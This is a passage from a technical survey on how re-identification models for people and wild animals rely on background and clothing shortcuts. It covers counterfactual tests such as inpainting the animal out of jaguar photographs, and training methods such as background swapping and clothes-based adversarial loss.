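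An excess of wrong matches that share a cue with the query, such as clothing colour, shows that errors are correlated with the cue, but the cue may not have caused them, because people who dress alike may also be alike in age, sex or build. Inspecting errors also misses every query on which the system found the right person by matching her coat.

Scoring by group counts correct matches as well as errors. The auditor groups queries by how they relate to their correct images, for instance by whether the person is wearing the same clothes, and compares accuracy between the groups. Lower accuracy when the cue is absent suggests that the system relied on it. However, the groups usually differ in other ways too, as when people in different clothes were also filmed on a different day.

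Another useful way to divide the images is by encounter. In *WildlifeReID-10k*, Adam, Čermák and colleagues (2024) combined 37 animal datasets into 140,488 images of 10,772 animals. They warn that many such datasets contain consecutive video frames or near-identical photographs from one encounter with an animal. A random split puts some of these in the training set and others in the test set, which inflates the scores. Near-copies can also be split between query and gallery, where they make easy correct matches that may rest on anything in the picture.

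Adam and colleagues split images by date where they could. For undated images, they linked any two pictures of one animal whose embedding similarity exceeded a threshold, and treated each linked group as one encounter. They checked the method on 45,637 dated images. A threshold of 0.97 grouped 5,601 images as near-duplicates, 685 of them wrongly. Thresholds chosen by eye for each dataset grouped 8,206, 464 of them wrongly.

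### Probing the embedding

Probing means training a simple classifier to predict a label, such as coat colour, from the embeddings of an unchanged network. Iodice and Mikolajczyk did this with camera labels. Accuracy above chance on new images shows that the embeddings contain information about the label.

The test images should show people who are not in the classifier's training images. If 100 people each wear one coat and all of them appear in the training images, the classifier can learn to identify each person and associate them with a coat colour. An embedding that described only faces would then seem to encode coat colour. Even a well-designed probe measures only whether the embedding encodes coat colour, so a good result is a reason to test whether the model uses it for matching.

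### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of a photograph by how much it contributed to the output. The calculation is simple if the embedding **z** is the average of the features $\mathbf{h}_p$ at *n* positions. Leaving aside the scaling to length one, the similarity to a query **a** is

$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{z}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{h}_p$$

and each term of the sum gives the colour for its position. A bright face shows that the features at the face raised the score. It does not show that the evidence came from the face, because the layers of a network mix information between positions. Suppose the face contributes 0.2 to a score and the coat 0.6. If a layer averages the features at the two positions, each contributes 0.4, and the map shows face and coat equally bright.

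Aniraj and colleagues measured this mixing in large pretrained networks, using photographs of birds and celebrities' faces. They divided each bird or face into parts and computed features for each part in two ways. Late masking passes the whole picture through the network, then averages the features inside the part. Early masking passes each part through the network in isolation, so nothing from the rest of the picture can affect its features.

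The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each part to predict attributes of the whole object, such as the colour of a bird's wing. Their measure, part specificity, is the mAP from the part where the attribute belongs minus the mAP from the other parts. It could be low because birds with dark heads tend to have dark wings. This correlation exists with both kinds of masking, so the difference in part specificity between them isolates the effect of mixing.

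Early masking gave higher part specificity than late masking in all seven networks that allowed the comparison, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.7 on birds and roughly 4 to 15 on faces. For DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, part specificity on faces was 0.036 with late masking and 0.266 with early masking (a perfect mAP is 1). With late masking, the wrong part of the face therefore predicted an attribute almost as well as the right one.

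A further test used chest X-rays on which radiologists had marked the signs of disease. For a network trained on X-rays, the part of the image that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the marked area in 53 per cent of cases with late masking. Early masking raised this to only 62 per cent, even though any overlap counted, so mixing was not the only reason the evidence seemed to lie in the wrong place.

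None of these tests involved re-identification, but they used networks of a kind that re-identification systems build on. In such a network, features at the face's position may contain information about the coat. Heat maps are therefore weaker evidence that a network trained on grey images uses bags, or that a clothes-suppressing method does not rely on clothes in colour photographs.

### Finding several shortcuts in one model

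A heat map averaged over a dataset can also hide a shortcut that affects only some of the images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that sorts images by where the shortcut seems to lie. The audit leaves the model unchanged, but the auditor must already suspect a particular attribute, such as background or gender.

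The method compares three models. In one test, the audited model predicts whether a celebrity is blond, after training on data in which 90 per cent of the blond people were women and 90 per cent of the others were men. A reference model learns the same task from roughly balanced data, and an attribute model learns to recognise gender. For each image, the software divides the three heat maps into a grid and ranks the cells by importance, which gives the lists **u** (audited), **w** (reference) and **v** (attribute). It then removes from **u** and **v** whatever a linear regression on **w** can predict, and correlates the remainders:

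$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}}=\operatorname{corr}(\mathbf{r}_{u|w},\,\mathbf{r}_{v|w})$$

A high value means that the audited model and the gender model emphasise the same places beyond what the hair colour task explains. Each cell's contribution is the product of its two standardised remainders. Swapping **v** and **w** in the calculation gives a second map for the evidence that belongs to the task. The software then looks for eight recurring patterns in these pairs of maps and describes each image as a mixture of them.

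In one pattern, nine of the ten most typical images were misclassified. Nine showed men and eight showed blond people, as expected if the model had learned to associate blond hair with women. To test whether the patterns predict errors in general, Achara and colleagues calculated an error rate for each pattern on half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half. On all five datasets, including Waterbirds and three medical ones, the top fifth of the ranking contained well over a fifth of the errors, so an auditor who can check only some of the images could start there.

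The maps are weaker evidence about what the model uses. When the researchers covered the 32 of 256 cells with the strongest task evidence, accuracy almost always fell more than when they covered random cells. Covering the cells with the strongest shortcut evidence had smaller and inconsistent effects. On Waterbirds, it widened the accuracy gap between the best and worst combinations of bird and background, although removing a shortcut should narrow that gap. The researchers caution that covered images are unfamiliar to the model.

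The formula also gives a cell a score of 4 whether both remainders are two standard deviations above average or both are two below, so a highlighted cell may be one that neither model relies on much. The audit was designed for classifiers, so to use it for person search, engineers would need heat maps for the similarity of two images and a reference model trained on people who appear in many different clothes.

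### Removing the jaguar from the picture

In a counterfactual test, the tester edits one cue in a copy of an image and runs the search again. If the ranking changes and the edit altered nothing else, the system used the cue. Altering only one cue is hard, because editing leaves traces and edited pictures may be unfamiliar to the network, as with Tian and colleagues' mean and random backgrounds.

What the test measures also depends on which images the tester edits. Editing only the query creates a conflict between cues and shows which one determines the match. Removing the person or animal from every query and gallery image shows how well the network can match using the background alone, though it may rely less on the background when the person or animal is visible.

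In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) edited every image in a set of jaguar photographs from a citizen-science project in the Brazilian Pantanal. The training set has 1,895 images of 31 jaguars, with 13 to 183 of each. The test set has 371 images, each used as a query against the other 370. The researchers averaged the scores for each jaguar before averaging across jaguars, so that often-photographed animals would not dominate the overall score.

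A segmentation program found the outline of the jaguar in each photograph. The researchers then made these versions, among others:

- The cut-out keeps the jaguar and removes the background.
- The black-silhouette version keeps the background and paints the jaguar black.
- The inpainted version keeps the background and replaces the jaguar with vegetation made by an image generator.

Replacing the jaguar with a black silhouette hides its coat pattern but keeps its outline, which shows the animal's pose, its size in the frame and how the photographer cropped the picture. Photographs from one encounter often share these features, and a network can easily encode a sharp black edge. Inpainting removes the silhouette. The generator filled a simplified shape around the animal instead of its exact outline, so the edge of the patch does not trace the legs and tail.

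The researchers' measure of context reliance is

$$\text{BG/FG}=\frac{\text{mAP on inpainted backgrounds}}{\text{mAP on cut-outs}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model finds the right jaguar equally well from the background and from the animal. The table shows 12 of the 16 models tested without further training on jaguars. The other four are variants of models in the table. The last column is for the flank test described below.

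| Model | Trained on | mAP, cut-out | mAP, inpainted | BG/FG | Ratio with black silhouette | Mirror similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2 | Wildlife | 29.2 | 15.1 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| HotSpotter | Hand-designed | 27.1 | 14.5 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 1.000 |
| MiewID-MSv3 | Wildlife | 30.4 | 17.8 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.746 |
| EVA-02 | General images | 30.3 | 20.0 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.997 |
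| DINOv3-ViT | General images | 29.6 | 22.8 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 0.963 |
| MegaDescriptor | Wildlife | 28.6 | 22.0 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 0.914 |
| C-RADIO-v4 | General images | 25.3 | 19.8 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.997 |
| ResNet-50 | General images | 22.7 | 20.5 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.958 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | General images | 20.9 | 20.9 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.985 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | General images | 19.9 | 20.6 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.981 |
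| meFeM-B | Human faces | 19.8 | 22.3 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 0.970 |
| I-JEPA | General images | 23.8 | 27.8 | 1.17 | 1.27 | 0.968 |

With the black silhouette, 12 of the 16 models did better without the jaguar's coat than with it, but only three did with inpainting. A tester who used only the silhouette version would therefore have attributed much of the outline's effect to the background. Inpainting may still leak some information, because the generator painted jungle into every picture, including any taken on an open riverbank, and the inpainted patch still shows roughly where the animal was.

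MiewID-MSv2 and EfficientNetV2-M have the same architecture but ratios of 0.52 and 1.03, so the difference comes from training. Even the lowest background score, 14.5, is far above the roughly 4 that a random ranking would give. This may be partly because the researchers removed near-duplicates by comparing cut-outs of the jaguar. Two photographs from one encounter could therefore both remain if the jaguar had moved, even with the same bushes behind it.

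The ratio does not measure how much a model uses the background. MiewID-MSv2 had an mAP of 29.7 on whole photographs and 29.2 on cut-outs, so it gained almost nothing from the backgrounds, even though it scored 15.1 on backgrounds alone. I-JEPA scored 27.8 on backgrounds alone but only 23.8 on whole photographs. If it had simply matched backgrounds whenever it could, adding the jaguar would not have lowered its score.

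A fall in the ratio can also mislead, because a model can become better at recognising jaguars without losing its ability to match backgrounds. This happened to two models after further training on jaguar cut-outs. MiewID-MSv2's ratio fell from 0.52 to 0.31, but its background score hardly changed, from 15.1 to 14.8, while its score on cut-outs rose to 47.2. DINOv3-ViT's ratio fell from 0.77 to 0.55 even though its background score rose slightly. Three other models, trained with a different geometry for the embedding space, did have lower background scores, between 10.5 and 12.9.

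### Left and right flanks

The rosettes on a jaguar's left flank differ from those on its right, so a mirrored photograph of the left flank shows a pattern that no jaguar has. Engineers routinely mirror training images to get more variety, which teaches a network to treat the two as equivalent. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues tested for this by comparing the cut-out *x* with its mirror image:

$$\text{mirror similarity}(x)=\cos\big(f(x),\,f(\operatorname{flip}(x))\big)$$

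where *f* is the network. A value near 1 means that mirroring hardly changes the embedding. The two MiewID models scored about 0.75, and most of the others above 0.95. The measure had no clear relation to BG/FG. EVA-02, for example, had one of the lower context ratios but almost ignored mirroring.

High mirror similarity does not by itself cause many false matches. MegaDescriptor placed the mirrored copy closer to another jaguar than to its original for only two of the 1,895 training images.

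A more direct test is to use a photograph of one flank to search for images of the other. The researchers selected 123 left-flank and 98 right-flank photographs and trained two versions of MiewID-MSv2, one with mirrored images. Mirroring lowered mAP on searches within the same flank from 71.6 to 63.2 and made almost no difference on searches across flanks (49.0 compared with 47.7). The researchers therefore advise against mirroring.

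The networks ranked the right jaguar first in more than half of the searches that compared opposite flanks, even though a jaguar's two flanks have different patterns. They had trained on other photographs of the same 31 jaguars, probably including both flanks of many of them, so they could have learned to link each animal's two patterns. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a network would match jaguars it has never seen.

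### Searching again without the animal

Upadhyay and colleagues extended the approach to 34 datasets and about 457,000 images. They ran each search on different views of the images, keeping the queries and galleries the same. One view keeps only the animal, and another shows only a black silhouette. The shortcut-only view fills the animal's outline with a flat neutral colour and keeps everything around it.

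Chance differs between datasets, so the researchers calculated the success rate of a random ranking, $R_{\text{rand}}$, for each. For rank-1 it is the average share of correct images in the gallery. If a system does better than chance on every view, their two scores are

$$\text{CFR}=\frac{\min(R_{\text{full}},R_{\text{animal}})-R_{\text{rand}}}{1-R_{\text{rand}}},\qquad \text{SSI}=\frac{R_{\text{shortcut}}-R_{\text{rand}}}{R_{\text{full}}-R_{\text{rand}}}$$

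CFR, for counterfactual foreground retrieval, is high only if the system succeeds both on whole images and on the animal alone. SSI, the shortcut signal indicator, is the share of ordinary success that remains without the animal's surface, with a maximum of 1. For species that people recognise by a coat or skin pattern, $R_{\text{shortcut}}$ is the better of the results from the shortcut-only and silhouette views. For whale tails and dorsal fins, it leaves out the silhouette view because the outline is the identity cue.

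For Eurasian lynx, the MiewID model ranked the right animal first for 75.6 per cent of whole images, 68.0 per cent of cut-out animals and 52.8 per cent of shortcut-only images. Chance was 1.9 per cent. CFR is therefore (68.0 − 1.9)/(100 − 1.9), or 67 per cent, and SSI is (52.8 − 1.9)/(75.6 − 1.9), or 69 per cent. The table gives MiewID's results for this and five other datasets, in per cent.

| Animals | Chance | Whole image | Animal only | Shortcut only | CFR | SSI |
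|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plains zebras | 3.0 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 3.2 | 94.6 | 0.2 |
| Whale sharks | 0.5 | 88.7 | 82.0 | 14.3 | 81.9 | 15.6 |
| Leopards | 1.1 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 38.9 | 89.0 | 41.3 |
| Eurasian lynx | 1.9 | 75.6 | 68.0 | 52.8 | 67.4 | 69.0 |
| Saimaa ringed seals | 0.7 | 43.9 | 33.0 | 31.3 | 32.5 | 70.9 |
| Amur tigers | 1.2 | 94.1 | 91.0 | 86.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 |

MiewID's ordinary accuracy is almost the same for zebras and tigers. With the shortcut-only view, it still finds the right tiger 86 per cent of the time, but the view is useless for zebras. The zebra pictures are crops of the flank, which leave little background to match, while the tiger pictures come from video filmed in zoos. Either the stripes or the surroundings would have been enough to identify the tigers, and we can't tell from the scores which MiewID used. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore read a high SSI as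 a warning about the dataset, not as proof that a model failed. They are more concerned about cases like the seals, where SSI is high and the animal alone is often not enough for a correct match.

The two scores can also distinguish models with similar accuracy. On humpback whales, MiewID ranked the right animal first for 88.8 per cent of queries and MegaDescriptor for 88.2 per cent, and their CFR was similar. But MiewID's SSI was 81 per cent, while MegaDescriptor's was 32 per cent.

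These models had trained on many of the datasets, so they might have memorised some backgrounds. The researchers also tested DINOv3, which had no training in re-identification. It found the right lynx slightly more often from the background alone (56.6 per cent) than from the animal alone (55.7 per cent). For the seals, it was right 39.1 per cent of the time from the background and 24.4 per cent from the animal.

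The filled animals in the shortcut-only view keep their outline, as the black jaguars do, so these figures do not measure the effect of background alone. MiewID found the right leopard 24.4 per cent of the time from silhouettes with no background. Inpainting would better separate the effects of outline and background.

Errors in the outlines seem to matter little. The automatic masks agreed closely with 400 hand-drawn ones, and moderate damage to their edges hardly changed the scores. The model's unfamiliarity with cut-out images matters more. When the researchers trained MegaDescriptor with cut-out animals half of the time, the number of datasets with low CFR and high SSI fell from seven to four. It fell to three when they used cut-outs three-quarters of the time. Some, but not all, of the apparent dependence on shortcuts therefore came from this unfamiliarity.

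### A test protocol for person search

The same design can test whether a model uses background and clothing colour to match images of people, if the tester edits only the query image. The edits should copy the background and clothing colours of a particular stranger in the gallery, because false matches occur when a stranger shares these cues with the query. The procedure below is a proposal based on these studies, not an established standard.

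1. **Choose the images.** For each query, include a gallery image of the same person in the same clothes, taken by another camera in a different place. Remove near-duplicates. Pick a stranger at random from the gallery, with a different background and different clothing colours.
2. **Make four versions of the query.** One keeps both cues, one takes the stranger's background, one takes the stranger's clothing colours, and one takes both. Inpaint the stranger out of the borrowed background so that no silhouette remains. Recolour the clothes without changing their folds, pattern or cut.
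3. **Process all four versions alike.** In the version that keeps both cues, cut the person out, paste her back onto her own background and run the recolouring software with her own colours. All four then contain the same kinds of editing traces.
4. **Run the searches.** For each version, record the similarity of the right person, the similarity of the stranger, and the right person's lead over the stranger.
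5. **Repeat with neutral edits.** Use a background and colours that match nobody in the gallery. If the right person's score falls just as far, but the stranger's does not rise, the edit has disturbed the network without making it prefer the stranger.

Invented results for the woman in the red coat show how to read the outcome.

| Query | Similarity, the woman | Similarity, the stranger | Her lead |
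|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues kept | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Stranger's background | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Stranger's clothing colours | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.68 | −0.15 |

Changing the background reduces the woman's lead over the stranger by 0.08, and changing the colours reduces it by 0.18. If the effects were additive, making both edits would reduce her lead by 0.26 and put her just behind. The actual reduction is 0.35, so each edit does more harm when combined with the other. Neither edit alone puts the stranger first, so a tester who varied one cue at a time would have passed the system.

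Across all queries, the tester should report the average effect of each edit and the share of searches in which the edit moves the stranger above the right person. Queries of the same person are not independent, so the tester should calculate the margin of error by resampling people, not images. With 200 people and one query each, a share of 15 per cent has a margin of about 5 percentage points either way.

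Running the test on two simple systems can show whether it works. A system that compares colour histograms should show a large colour effect. A network that receives only greyscale images should show almost none, provided that the old and new colours convert to the same grey, as the red and teal in the earlier example do.

The acceptable size of a colour effect depends on how much time the search covers. If it covers weeks or months, the tester should add real photographs of people in changed clothes and score them separately for familiar and new backgrounds. These photographs have no editing traces, although other things change along with the clothes. If recolouring has a large effect but real changes of clothes have little, the tester should first suspect that traces left by the editing software caused the difference.

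## Training models to rely less on context

If a counterfactual test shows that a system's matches depend on background or clothing, engineers can retrain the system to use these cues less. They can edit the training images, change the loss function, or give more weight to examples in which context is misleading. Each method needs information that identity labels don't provide, such as masks, outfit labels or pictures of one subject in two settings.

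### Editing the training images

Tian and colleagues randomly replaced the backgrounds of training pictures to make the backgrounds less useful for identifying people. Roder and Schweighofer automated this method for image classifiers, using only a few hundred roughly labelled pictures (*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, 2026).

An annotator divides some of the training pictures into a coarse grid and marks the squares that contain the object. For Waterbirds, marking 287 pictures, about 5 per cent of the training set, was enough. A small network learns from the marks to separate object from background in the other pictures, and an image generator fills the hole where each object was removed. During training, the software resizes, shifts and rotates an object and pastes it onto a background from a picture of a randomly chosen class. About half of the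 waterbirds therefore end up on land.

The hardest Waterbirds test removed every exception from the training set, leaving only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. An ordinary network trained on this set was 33.4 per cent accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background (its worst-group accuracy). Background swapping raised this to 92.2 per cent, and overall accuracy from 68.4 to 95.1 per cent. On a synthetic set of four vehicle types in four settings, it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5 to 87.2 per cent, or to 90.1 per cent with exact outlines.

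The gains were smaller on Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures. In its hardest version, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3 to 64.3 per cent. Without training on the task, CLIP reached 79.9 per cent on that version but only 31.5 per cent on Waterbirds, so a large pretrained network is not a reliable substitute for swapping.

The method assumes that the mask contains the whole object. When Roder and Schweighofer marked only the squares that a bird filled completely, accuracy fell sharply. Such a mask cuts off the edges of the bird and can leave them in the background, where they reappear behind another bird. Marking every square that contained even one pixel of the bird did little harm, although each bird then kept a strip of its old background. The quality of the filling mattered less. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points.

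The two researchers acknowledge that pasting can also put an object in an impossible place or at the wrong size. In person search, pasting leaves the light on the person unchanged. If a woman is filmed under a yellow street lamp, her coat keeps its yellow tint when the software pastes her onto a sunny street, so her image still shows which camera took it.

Masking removes the background instead of replacing it. Engineers then have to mask every query and gallery image too, which adds computation and lets segmentation errors affect every search. Roder and Schweighofer preferred swapping backgrounds because it requires masks only during training.

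Colour jitter randomly changes the brightness, contrast and colours of a training picture. It is based on the assumption that colour is of little use in identifying the subject, but it changes the colour of skin and hair as well as clothing. It also leaves backgrounds such as lakes recognisable. When Roder and Schweighofer combined it with two methods that mix pictures together, worst-group accuracy on the hardest Waterbirds test fell from 33.4 to 15.9 per cent. They suspect that this combination strengthened the bias towards backgrounds, but their test doesn't show how much of the drop colour jitter caused.

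Converting training images to grey removes colour completely, but the results are mixed. When Pathak and Rawat (2025) tried this with a large pretrained network in *Colors See Colors Ignore*, rank-1 accuracy across changes of clothes on LTCC fell from 44.9 to 38.3 per cent. They think the grey images differed too much from the colour images used in pretraining. CASE-Net, which did well on recoloured clothes, trains on both grey and colour images and uses adversarial training to make their embeddings similar.

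Synthetic clothing changes alter what a person is wearing in an image. *Learning Shape Representations for Clothing Variations in Person Re-Identification* describes two methods, recolouring real photographs and rendering computer-generated people in different outfits. Recolouring keeps the cut of the clothes, so a network can still match people by a long coat or a hood. Rendering can change the cut too, but the people don't look quite real. Both methods rely on the person staying the same when the clothes change.

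If an editing program gives a woman a narrower build along with her new coat, the picture still carries her name and teaches the network that build is unreliable. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calculates how many such errors a simple linear model can tolerate. Let *p* be the probability that the identity evidence points to the right label, and *r* the confidence in a label that the unedited context cues would justify if they all agreed. The model still classifies every combination of cues correctly, as long as the identity evidence is intact, if the share of faulty edits stays below

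$$\delta^*=\frac{p-r}{2p-1}$$

Suppose the identity evidence is right 95 per cent of the time, and background, clothing and hair each agree with the label 80 per cent of the time. Background and hair each multiply the odds by 4, so together they justify a confidence of 16/17, or 94 per cent. If the edits change only the clothing, the tolerance is therefore about 1 per cent. It rises to 17 per cent if the edits also change the background, and to 50 per cent if they change all three.

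A model can lose its tolerance of faulty edits when identity and context otherwise always agree in the training data. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single faulty edit among 1,000 examples drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. The faulty example had the wrong identity evidence but the right context, so only a rule based on context could fit the whole training set. Limiting the size of the weights restored some tolerance.

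### Clothes-based adversarial loss

*Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* (Gu, Chang and colleagues, 2022) changes the loss instead of the images. Its clothes-based adversarial loss (CAL) needs a label for every outfit. Each label belongs to one person, so identical red coats owned by two people count as different classes. Annotators therefore only need to sort each person's own pictures by outfit.

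Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the embedding network stays fixed while a classifier learns to name the outfit. If **f** is the embedding of an image and $\boldsymbol{\varphi}_j$ is the classifier's list of numbers for outfit *j*, both scaled to length one, the loss for an image showing outfit *y* is

$$L_C=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{f}\cdot\boldsymbol{\varphi}_y/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\mathbf{f}\cdot\boldsymbol{\varphi}_j/\tau)}$$

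In the second step, the classifier stays fixed and the network trains on the ordinary identity loss plus

$$L_{CA}=-\sum_{c\in S^+}q(c)\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{f}\cdot\boldsymbol{\varphi}_c/\tau)}{\exp(\mathbf{f}\cdot\boldsymbol{\varphi}_c/\tau)+\sum_{j\in S^-}\exp(\mathbf{f}\cdot\boldsymbol{\varphi}_j/\tau)}$$

Here $S^+$ contains all the outfits of the person in the image, $S^-$ contains everyone else's, and the weights $q(c)$ add up to one. Each fraction compares one of the person's outfits with other people's outfits, but not with the person's other outfits. The loss is therefore low only if the embedding lies near all of that person's outfits and far from everyone else's.

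Suppose Ana has a red coat and a blue one, and Bea has a green one. For a picture of Ana in red, suppose the exponentials are 8 for Ana's red coat, 1 for her blue coat and 1 for Bea's coat. The classifier then gives the red coat a probability of 80 per cent. The fractions in $L_{CA}$ are 8/9 and 1/2, so with equal weights the loss is 0.41. If training moves the embedding until the exponentials are 4, 4 and 1, both fractions become 0.8 and $L_{CA}$ falls to 0.22. The classifier's loss rises from 0.22 to 0.81 because it can no longer distinguish Ana's two coats, though it still separates both from Bea's.

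Training the network only to make the outfit classifier fail does not work, because each outfit label also identifies its wearer. When Gu and colleagues tried this on LTCC, rank-1 accuracy across changes of clothes was 9.2 per cent, compared with 28.1 per cent for identity training alone and 40.1 per cent for CAL. On PRCC, CAL raised this accuracy from 45.6 to 55.2 per cent.

In practice, the researchers give the outfit in the picture more weight than the others. With *K* outfits, it has weight $1-\epsilon+\epsilon/K$ and each of the others has $\epsilon/K$. They set ε to 0.1 to avoid losing too much accuracy when clothes stay the same. In Ana's case the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so moving to exponentials of 4, 4 and 1 would raise the loss from 0.15 to 0.22, while moving to 8, 4 and 1 would lower it to 0.12. The network therefore brings the blue coat closer while keeping it distinguishable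 from the red one.

The trained network behaves the same way. At the end of training on LTCC, the classifier still gave the correct outfit a probability of 0.6 to 1 for most images, and gave the person's other outfits probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.1. CAL evidently reduces the influence of clothing without removing all clothing information from the embedding.

CAL also can't discourage a cue that stays the same across a person's outfits. Most people in the training pictures wore the same shoes when they changed clothes, and CAL's heat maps still highlight the shoes. The filming date can replace missing outfit labels, since people seen on different days have probably changed clothes. On DeepChange, this raised rank-1 accuracy from 50.6 to 54.0 per cent.

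### Colour statistics in place of outfit labels

CSCI, the method in *Colors See Colors Ignore*, needs no outfit labels because it calculates a description of colour from each picture. It uses a transformer, a network that cuts the crop into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Two further tokens collect information from the patches. The identity token becomes the embedding, and the colour token learns to predict the picture's colour histogram. The loss is

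$$L=L_{\mathrm{ID}}+L_{\mathrm{triplet}}+L_{\mathrm{colour}}+\left|\cos(\mathbf{f}_{\mathrm{colour}},\mathbf{f}_{\mathrm{ID}})\right|$$

where $L_{\mathrm{colour}}$ is the squared error of the predicted histogram. The last term is zero when the two tokens are at a right angle, so training pushes the identity token away from the direction that describes colour.

In an ordinary transformer, the identity token and the colour token would also exchange information with each other. To prevent this, Pathak and Rawat calculate each exchange twice, once without the colour token and once without the identity token, and average the results for the patches. On PRCC, this method gave a rank-1 accuracy of 66.2 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent for the ordinary exchange, and added about 4 per cent to the computation. Only the identity token is needed for searching.

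CSCI raised rank-1 accuracy across changes of clothes from 44.9 to 47.8 per cent on LTCC and from 61.6 to 66.6 per cent on PRCC. These gains of 2.9 and 5.0 points come from different kinds of histogram. The kind that did best on LTCC gained 4.6 points on PRCC, while the kind that did best on PRCC gained only 1.8 points on LTCC. LTCC's test set is small, so the 2.9-point gain there may come from only a few people.

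Using outfit labels instead of colour histograms gave 46.3 per cent on LTCC, so the histograms were at least as useful. One reason may be that a histogram also reflects the background and lighting, which an outfit label does not. But a red coat in front of a grey wall can have a similar histogram to a grey coat in front of a red wall.

Pathak and Rawat acknowledge that identity information may leak into the colour token. When they grouped pictures by this token, some groups contained people with similar poses or faces instead of similar colours. If so, separating the two tokens would also remove some identity information from the embedding. A completely separate branch for colour might solve this, but would need more computation. Among the remaining errors, they found false matches between people with similar poses, bags or rare clothing colours such as yellow.

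The identity token can also encode colour even when it is orthogonal to the colour token. Suppose the colour token is (1, 0, 0) and the identity token is (0, 1, *t*), where *t* is positive for a red coat and negative for a blue one. Their cosine is zero, but *t* still depends on the coat's colour and can affect the ranking. Testing for this requires changing the coat, as in the earlier counterfactual protocol.

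### Text descriptions that separate identity from clothing

Liang and Rawat (2025) use language to specify what the embedding should keep in *DIFFER*. A vision-language model writes separate descriptions of each training picture. One, which they call biometric, covers age, gender, height and build, while others cover clothing, hairstyle, pose or surroundings. A language model merges each person's biometric descriptions into a single text, which is shared by all pictures of that person. A text encoder then turns each description into a list of numbers.

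Small added layers, one for each kind of description, transform the image embedding so that it can be compared with the texts. For a batch of *B* pictures, the loss for picture *k* is

$$L_k=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{v}_k,\mathbf{t}_k))}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\cos(\mathbf{v}_k,\mathbf{t}_j))}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_k$ is the transformed embedding and $\mathbf{t}_j$ is the description of picture *j*. The loss is low when the picture is closer to its own description than to the others. For the biometric text, the image network and the added layer both train to lower it.

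For clothing, the added layer still trains to lower the loss, but the image network trains to raise it. A gradient reversal layer does both in one pass by multiplying the correction by a negative number before it reaches the image network. If a batch has one picture of a red coat and one of a blue coat, guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.69. If the added layer gets a lower loss, the embedding still encodes the difference between the coats in a form the layer can use, and the reversed correction changes the embedding to make the coats harder to tell apart.

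At search time, the system needs only the image network. Liang and Rawat report that rank-1 accuracy rose by 3.6 points on LTCC, 3.4 on PRCC, 2.5 on Celeb-ReID-light and 1 on the video dataset CCVID.

Text can describe hairstyles and poses that would be hard to sort into fixed classes, but the descriptions don't always separate biometric features from clothing. In one of the paper's examples, the biometric text lists short dark hair and glasses, and the clothing text lists the glasses too. Training then pushes the network both to keep information about the glasses and to remove it. The descriptions can also introduce mistakes about age or gender into the training data.

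### When context and label never disagree

Older methods for classifiers concentrate on the training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to Waterbirds in 2020, sorts the pictures into groups *g* by label and context and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in g}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

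where θ stands for the network's weights and ℓ is the ordinary loss. In Waterbirds, only 56 of 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A network could misclassify all of them and still be right 98.8 per cent of the time, so ordinary training gives it little reason to improve on them. The group method pays attention to them as soon as they become the worst group.

Last-layer retraining, published by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson in 2023, replaces only the final layer of a trained network. Engineers fit the new layer to a set of images with equal numbers from each group. This works if the network already encodes both the bird and the background, and only the old final layer weighted them badly. The method doesn't transfer directly to person search, because re-identification systems discard the final layer after training. Engineers would have to add a new layer on top of the embedding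 and fit it to pairs of images, such as one person in two outfits.

Both methods fail if the exceptions are missing. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from Roder and Schweighofer.

| Method | Extra information | Exceptions in training | No exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group optimisation | Group labels | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
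| Chang and colleagues (2021) | Exact outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | 287 coarse masks | above 92.7% | 92.2% |

If the training pictures include no exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background, only two groups remain, and each contains all the pictures of one class. Balancing these groups balances the classes but leaves the link between bird and background intact. Market-1501 has a similar gap. Nobody in it changes clothes, so reweighting its pictures can't show the network the same person in a different coat.

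Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training pictures in which the type of bird always matched the background. They also used 128 pictures of 64 birds, each shown once on land and once on water, with no labels for the type of bird.

They first calculated the average difference between the embeddings of the water and land versions of these birds. Scaled to length one, this gives a direction **v** that represents the background. They then added a penalty to the loss when the network's answer depended on that direction. In one version, the total is

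$$L=L_{\mathrm{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla s(\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{v})^2\big]$$

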